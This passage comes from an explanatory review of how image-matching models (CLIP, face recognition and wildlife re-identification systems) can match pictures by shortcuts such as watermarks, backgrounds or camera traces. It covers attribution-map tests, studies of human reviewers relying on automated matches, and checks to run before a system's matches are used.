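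A watermark can raise a similarity score even if it predicted nothing during training. Two images with the same conspicuous watermark may have similar embeddings because the model never learned to ignore it. An attribution map for a single match should therefore be judged by how much the score changes when the watermarks are removed, not by whether the watermark predicted the class.

The evidence that CLIP relied on the logo to match the garbage trucks is fairly strong despite these doubts. BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but not for SimCLR or Barlow Twins, which received the same two photographs, so contrast alone can't explain the result. Adding a logo to other pictures also affected CLIP the most.

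Kauffmann and colleagues' result for the COVID-19 X-rays is less secure. An attribution map might highlight white lettering on a dark scan under almost any circumstances, and they did not report a test with the lettering erased.

*Less is More* (2025) describes a case where a watermark misled an attribution method used on ImageBind, a model that embeds several kinds of input, including pictures and text. The method's map missed the chameleon in the picture. The map also did poorly when the researchers tested whether the highlighted parts mattered to the model, so they blame the method rather than the model.

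A map without a highlighted tag is also weak evidence that the match involves no shortcut. If both lamp pictures have the same soft focus, the blur could raise their similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that a heat map might not show this effect.

### Tests on similarity models

An attribution is faithful if it shows what the model used. The digit-sequence test for BiLRP checked this on a small network with known matches, and Williford, May and Byrne (2020) did something similar with photographs in *Explainable Face Recognition*. They altered one region of a face, such as the nose or eyebrows, until a face-matching model treated it as a different person. Only the altered region can explain why the model distinguishes the altered face from the original, so an attribution should highlight that region.

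The attribution method receives another photograph of the same person and has to mark the region in it. The researchers replace the marked pixels with pixels from an altered copy of that photograph and check whether the model now recognises the new person. They also count the pixels the method wrongly marked outside the altered region.

When methods could wrongly mark 1% of those pixels, the best method for each of three face-matching models changed the identity in 25% to 44% of cases. With 5% allowed, it succeeded in 64% to 82%. An older method, excitation backprop, succeeded in only 3% to 14% with the 1% limit. Good attributions clearly contain information about a match, but they often miss the relevant region when few errors are allowed.

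However, the altered regions are all parts of the face, so the test provides little evidence about shortcuts. DISE, the best method for two of the models, covers small areas of the picture and measures the effect, but it chooses those areas from places that an earlier heat map marked as important. According to Williford and colleagues, this effectively prevents DISE from covering unimportant background, but it would also prevent DISE from detecting that the background mattered.

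The deletion and insertion tests are more common and need no altered faces. The deletion test covers the most important pixels first and measures how quickly accuracy falls. The insertion test adds those pixels first to a blank picture and measures how quickly accuracy rises. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) compares nine methods this way. The paper's own method, CorrRISE, hides random patches of a face 1,000 times and correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score. The table gives the area under each curve, in percent, for five methods on a standard collection of faces.

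| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 |
| RISE | 34.46 | 82.82 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 |

The test can identify a poor method, since Grad-CAM is far behind, but it is less useful for choosing among the best. CorrRISE comes first but beats xFace by only 0.02 points on insertion. On maps of what makes two faces look different, CorrRISE did worst of the four methods tested.

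Lu and colleagues also gave the face-matching network random weights, and CorrRISE then produced meaningless maps. A method that ignored the model could still produce plausible maps by highlighting the middle of every face. This test rules that out for CorrRISE, but it can't show that the maps for the trained network are right.

Deletion has the same weakness as painting the surroundings grey because the edit itself can change the result, as *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) points out. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of classifiers, adds that results can be good on deletion but poor on insertion, or the reverse. Dreyer and colleagues avoid strange-looking pictures by removing components inside CLIP instead of pixels. Gradient-based attributions of the score between a picture and a class name did best overall in their tests, and a random order did worst.

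These results are also averages. A method that always highlighted the eyes and nose would probably do well on ordinary faces, because most matches depend on them. But it would fail on the rare pair that matched because of a tag, which is the pair a user looking for shortcuts cares about.

### When methods agree or disagree

Different attribution methods can make the same mistake, so running a second one may not expose an error in the first. All five methods in the watermark study highlighted the watermark, even for models that did not use it as a clue. Their agreement is weak evidence because they all pass signals backwards through the network. A method that works by covering up parts of the picture would be a more independent check because its errors have other causes.

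Attribution maps can disagree without either being wrong. For one face match, Lu and colleagues' method and xFace highlighted the nose and beard, FGGB the nose, and xSSAB the eyebrows. The four methods' deletion scores on that collection were all between 14.3 and 15.2. If either the beard or the eyebrows would be enough for a match, the maps that highlight them may both be partly right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies networks that plan delivery routes, found that three methods were almost equally faithful but emphasised different kinds of input.

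Editing the highlighted region is a more direct test of whether the model relies on it than making another map. The test is most convincing when researchers form a guess from the map and then edit pictures they haven't looked at yet, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the trucks.

### Striking pairs and tempting readings

Published maps usually show selected pairs, and selection can make chance look like a finding. Suppose an image is divided into 196 patches, a tag covers four of them, and a useless method puts its highest value on a random patch. The highest value would land on the tag in about 2% of maps, so a researcher who looked through 500 maps would find about ten such examples, enough to fill a figure. To judge the examples, a reader needs to know how many maps the researcher looked at and how the researcher chose which to show.

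Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) reduces this problem by grouping the attribution maps of many pictures, so that a shortcut can appear as a cluster. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with collections in which very few pictures break the link between shortcut and class. Those few pictures are often the ones that would expose the shortcut.

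People can also read more into a map than it contains. Lu and colleagues conclude that CorrRISE has no significant bias across demographic groups, but they show only eight pairs of faces from varied groups, too few to support that conclusion. Williford and colleagues conclude from their maps that face-matching models overlook moles and scars. But one of their methods, subtree EBP, found altered eyebrows in only 6.5% of cases for one model at the stricter setting, because it couldn't separate them from the eyes. It might well also miss a mole that the model does use.

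### Do people notice shortcuts?

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty model. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to rate a dog-breed classifier. A rating of 1 meant they would definitely not recommend using it, and 5 meant they definitely would. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some people saw heat maps, and others saw the most influential training pictures or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

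| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. TCAV probably helped because it can test for a specific shortcut, though someone has to suspect that shortcut first. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations works without a warning. This slightly understates how useful the heat maps were, since people who saw them rated the shortcut model 3 and the normal model 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and that rating would hardly stop anyone from using the model.

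Attributions that score better on faithfulness tests may not be much more useful to people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared these scores with how useful attributions were in practice. The attributions helped people on two datasets but not on ImageNet, and neither deletion nor insertion scores predicted the benefit well.

None of these people were looking at pairs of matched pictures. The experiment by Plummer and colleagues used a similarity model, but asked people to guess its scores rather than find a planted shortcut. To adapt Adebayo and colleagues' study to image search, researchers would train one model to respond to tags and compare it with a normal one. Users might do better than they did with the dog classifier, because the same tag in both pictures is easy to spot, or worse if the map also highlights plausible details, as PAIR-X does when it joins the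 eyes and noses of two different dogs.

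## What should be checked before a match is relied on?

Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population by photographing it in two surveys and counting how many individuals appear in both. The simplest formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = M × C / R

M is the number of individuals identified in the first survey, C is the number identified in the second, and R is the number in the second that match one from the first. If each survey finds 50 animals and 10 in the second match animals from the first, a fifth of the second survey's animals were already known. The 50 animals from the first survey are then probably about a fifth of the population, so the population size, N, is about 250.

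Suppose the matching system relies partly on the background. If five of the ten recaptured animals have moved to new surroundings and the system misses them, R falls to 5 and the estimate doubles to 500. If the system instead finds all ten but also wrongly matches five new animals to others photographed at the same camera site, R rises to 15 and the estimate falls to 167. If both errors occur, R stays at 10 and the estimate at 250, even though ten of the 50 identifications are wrong, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the matches are correct.

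The same error rate produces more errors in the larger group. With 10 recaptured animals and 40 new ones, a 10% error rate in each group loses one true match and adds four false ones, giving an R of 13 and a population estimate of 192.

When people do the matching, missed matches may be more common than false ones. In *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020) gave eight observers photographs of 16 captive snow leopards from 40 occasions. The observers misclassified 12.5% of the occasions, and they split one animal into two far more often than they merged two into one. Population estimates based on their matches, using a more elaborate model than Lincoln–Petersen, were 35% too high on average (33% for experts and 37% for non-experts). The researchers had removed the backgrounds, so these errors were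 not shortcut matches, but they show how much a moderate error rate can distort a count.

### What a wrong match costs in other uses

The usual harm from shortcut matching in a product search is a page of irrelevant results. The shopper can see that the results are wrong and try again, but won't know about suitable products the search missed.

A doctor might search an archive for scans that resemble a new patient's and look up the diagnoses. Suppose one hospital mostly screens healthy people, so 90% of its scans show no disease. If the model matches scans by the machine that took them, a search for a patient there with a tumour could return ten "similar" cases, about nine of them healthy. The agreement among those nine could falsely reassure the doctor, because it only reflects the hospital's mix of patients. This error is harder to notice than a page of wrong products because the doctor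 doesn't know the right answer. The X-rays that PubMedCLIP matched by their annotations suggest that the risk is real.

When police search a face database, a false match can lead them to an innocent person, and the last safeguard is often a human reviewer. The strictest setting tested in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) allows one false match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, a search of a million people would still produce one false match on average. At a setting of one in 10,000, it would produce 100. If the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong.

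### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Most people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, ran passport photographs through commercial software and showed 36 students the eight most similar faces for each. Half of the lists included an older picture of the same person. For adult faces, the students answered correctly on 45.1% of the lists. Always answering that the person was absent would have scored 50%, but would never have caught a fraudulent application. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training or selection can help.

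Face recognition has improved greatly since then, but the errors that remain may be harder for people to catch. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people, each wrongly matched by one of four commercial algorithms. The reviewers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter threshold. Their success also varied by algorithm, though there were only nine such pairs for each, so part of this variation may come from the particular faces. The photographs were all high-quality and passport-style, so the study is weak evidence about matches caused by a shared camera or background.

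Those reviewers did not see the algorithm's answer. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's.

The system was wrong on six pairs, which gave 774 judgements. In 138 of them, people changed a correct answer to follow the system. In 1,513 of the 9,288 judgements where the system was correct, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Its advice therefore helped overall but made people worse at catching its errors. The faces disappeared before the advice came up, so people could not look again, whereas a real reviewer usually can.

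*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that an earlier decision affected the judgements of 376 volunteers, regardless of whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's decision had more influence when the faces wore masks. If other kinds of poor picture have the same effect, reviewers will rely more on the algorithm when its decisions are harder for them to check.

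Many experiments also make mismatched pairs unrealistically common. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe earlier work in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In their own experiments, a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, and a real face recognition system classified every pair correctly. No participant did as well, although all of them knew the system had been over 99.9% accurate on similar pairs. People who saw only the system's answer of "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards "match" than people who saw its similarity score, but the two groups were equally accurate.

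Scores can influence reviewers too. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a suspect's picture with three similar-looking faces of people who were presumably innocent. Each face had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. The scores did not affect whom they chose as the culprit, but 110 of the 149 chose one of the three. In a second task, participants most often chose the person whose randomly assigned description mentioned similar past crimes. Most participants did badly on an attention check, so careful examiners might do better.

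A shortcut that misleads the model can also mislead a reviewer. Someone who sees the same fallen log behind two lynx may accept the match before comparing the coats. Johansson and colleagues prevented this by removing the backgrounds, and a reviewing tool could do the same with masks. It could also hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners recommend both, because examiners in an experiment more often accepted whichever print was at the top of the list. If the location is useful evidence, the reviewer can consider it after judging the coat.

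### Do explanations help reviewers?

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested image classifiers' explanations on 354 people checking labels for everyday photographs and 355 checking labels for birds. The classifiers label a picture by finding similar training pictures. One classifier compared whole images and mislabelled an ibex as a parachute because the parachute pictures had a similar blue sky with clouds. Another took the 50 most similar pictures, re-ranked them by five pairs of matching patches, and showed those pairs to the user. It labelled the ibex correctly, based mostly on the animal.

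People who saw the matching patches rejected wrong labels more accurately than people who saw any other explanation tested. The five pairs of patches they saw determine the re-ranking, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards. But a whole-image comparison chooses the 50 candidates before the re-ranking, and the background may have kept the right picture out. The patch features also come from a late layer, so they contain information from the surrounding parts of the image.

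The study is only indirect evidence about identifying individuals, because its users judged what kind of thing a picture showed and half of the labels were wrong. Wild Me, an animal identification platform, has said it intends to use PAIR-X for all its patterned species, but Shrack and colleagues did not measure reviewers' error rates with it. A useful trial would show reviewers correct and incorrect matches, with and without PAIR-X's explanations, and count how many they accept. Some of the incorrect matches would pair images with the same background.

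### Checks to run before using the system

Since reviewers miss many errors, it is better to look for shortcuts before anyone relies on the matches. The first step is to write down which features the model is supposed to match on, because the other checks depend on that list.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on later dates, new places and new cameras | Accuracy that depends on familiar conditions | The feature responsible; shortcuts that stay with the object, such as a collar |
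| Search with only the object, then with only the background | Whether each is enough for a match | What the model uses when both are visible |
| Swap the backgrounds | Matches that change with the surroundings | Clothing, writing on the object and camera traces |
| Compute attributions for random pairs and top matches | Regions that nobody had thought to edit | Shortcuts spread over the whole picture |
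| Inspect the highest-scoring errors | Shortcuts that already cause wrong matches | Correct matches made through a shortcut |

Testers should report the results for new dates, places and cameras separately, but small groups give uncertain figures. If 10 of 20 queries from a new camera succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. Ageing or different weather may also lower accuracy, so a fall is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of a shortcut.

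Searches with only the object or only the background can give results that are hard to interpret. On pictures of nyala, an African antelope, Upadhyay and colleagues found that MegaDescriptor's Retrieval@1 was 77.2% with the full image, 46.0% with the animal alone and 9.5% with the animal painted over. Removing the background lowered the score by 31 points, even though the background alone identified few animals. The editing itself may have disrupted the matching, the masks may have removed part of the animal, or the model may need both parts together. The researchers say their test does not identify the exact source of a shortcut. They recommend also examining sample pictures, the dataset's records, the training and test split, and attributions.

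A demanding test is to paste the query animal onto the background of a wrong gallery image. If that gallery image then becomes the top match, the background outweighs the animal. Pasting the animal into another photograph of its original location, with the same editing tool, helps to show how much of the change comes from the editing. Testing for camera and compression traces requires editing the whole picture instead.

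Attributions for a match should be compared with those for random pairs. Suppose a top match scores 0.80, and 0.32 of that (40%) comes from matching background with background. If random pairs score 0.30 on average, with 0.25 coming from the background, then the background accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.50 by which the top match exceeds them. Any suspicious region should then be edited to confirm that the score depends on it.

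Reviewers should check the top matches for randomly chosen queries, not just the most striking ones. If a shortcut causes 5% of matches, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though a reviewer still has to recognise the shortcut.

Inspecting confident errors requires reliable labels. Among the dog faces, Shrack and colleagues found that several high-scoring "wrong" pairs were mislabelled copies of the same picture, with changes such as rotation or cropping. Pairs of the same individual with unusually low scores are also worth inspecting, because in a wildlife survey they are missed recaptures, which can double the population estimate.

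For a population count, the measured error rates can also be used to correct the estimate. If m is the share of true recaptures that the system misses and f is the share of new animals that it falsely matches, then

corrected R = (observed R − f × C) / (1 − m − f)

With an observed R of 13, a C of 50 and both error rates at 10%, the corrected R is (13 − 5) / 0.8 = 10, which brings the estimate back up from 192 to 250. The error rates must come from tests under conditions like those of the survey, because a test on near-copies would underestimate m and leave the estimate wrong.

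### What existing rules require

Some wildlife surveys have rules for comparing coat markings. In *Vigorous Dynamics Underlie a Stable Population of the Endangered Snow Leopard*, a study in Mongolia, researchers treated two pictures as the same animal only if at least three markings agreed, and as different animals only if at least three differed. They discarded encounters that met neither condition. For *Spatial variation in population-density of snow leopards in a multiple use landscape*, two observers identified the animals independently.

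Such rules discourage people from matching by background, but they are the methods of individual projects, not a standard for the field. They also can't recover a true match that a model has left off the shortlist. Two observers may both be wrong. In the experiment by Johansson and colleagues, seven of the eight observers misclassified the same set of photographs. The researchers also say that camera-trap studies of animals with distinctive markings rarely report how they identified individuals.

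For face recognition, Edakoth and colleagues say that governments typically require a system to miss fewer than 5% of true matches while accepting no more than 0.1% of false ones. A system could meet these limits by using a shortcut if the test pictures contained it. They also cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, which divides a biometric system into data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. This division helps to show where a person might step in, but not what a match is based on. According to Stewart and Kukucka, many agencies don't require the people who use these systems to be trained in face recognition.

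The survey rules and accuracy limits described here do not require background-only searches or background swaps. Formal standards may include other requirements, but even without one, a buyer can ask a supplier how accurate the model is on images from new cameras and new places, and for the results with the background removed.
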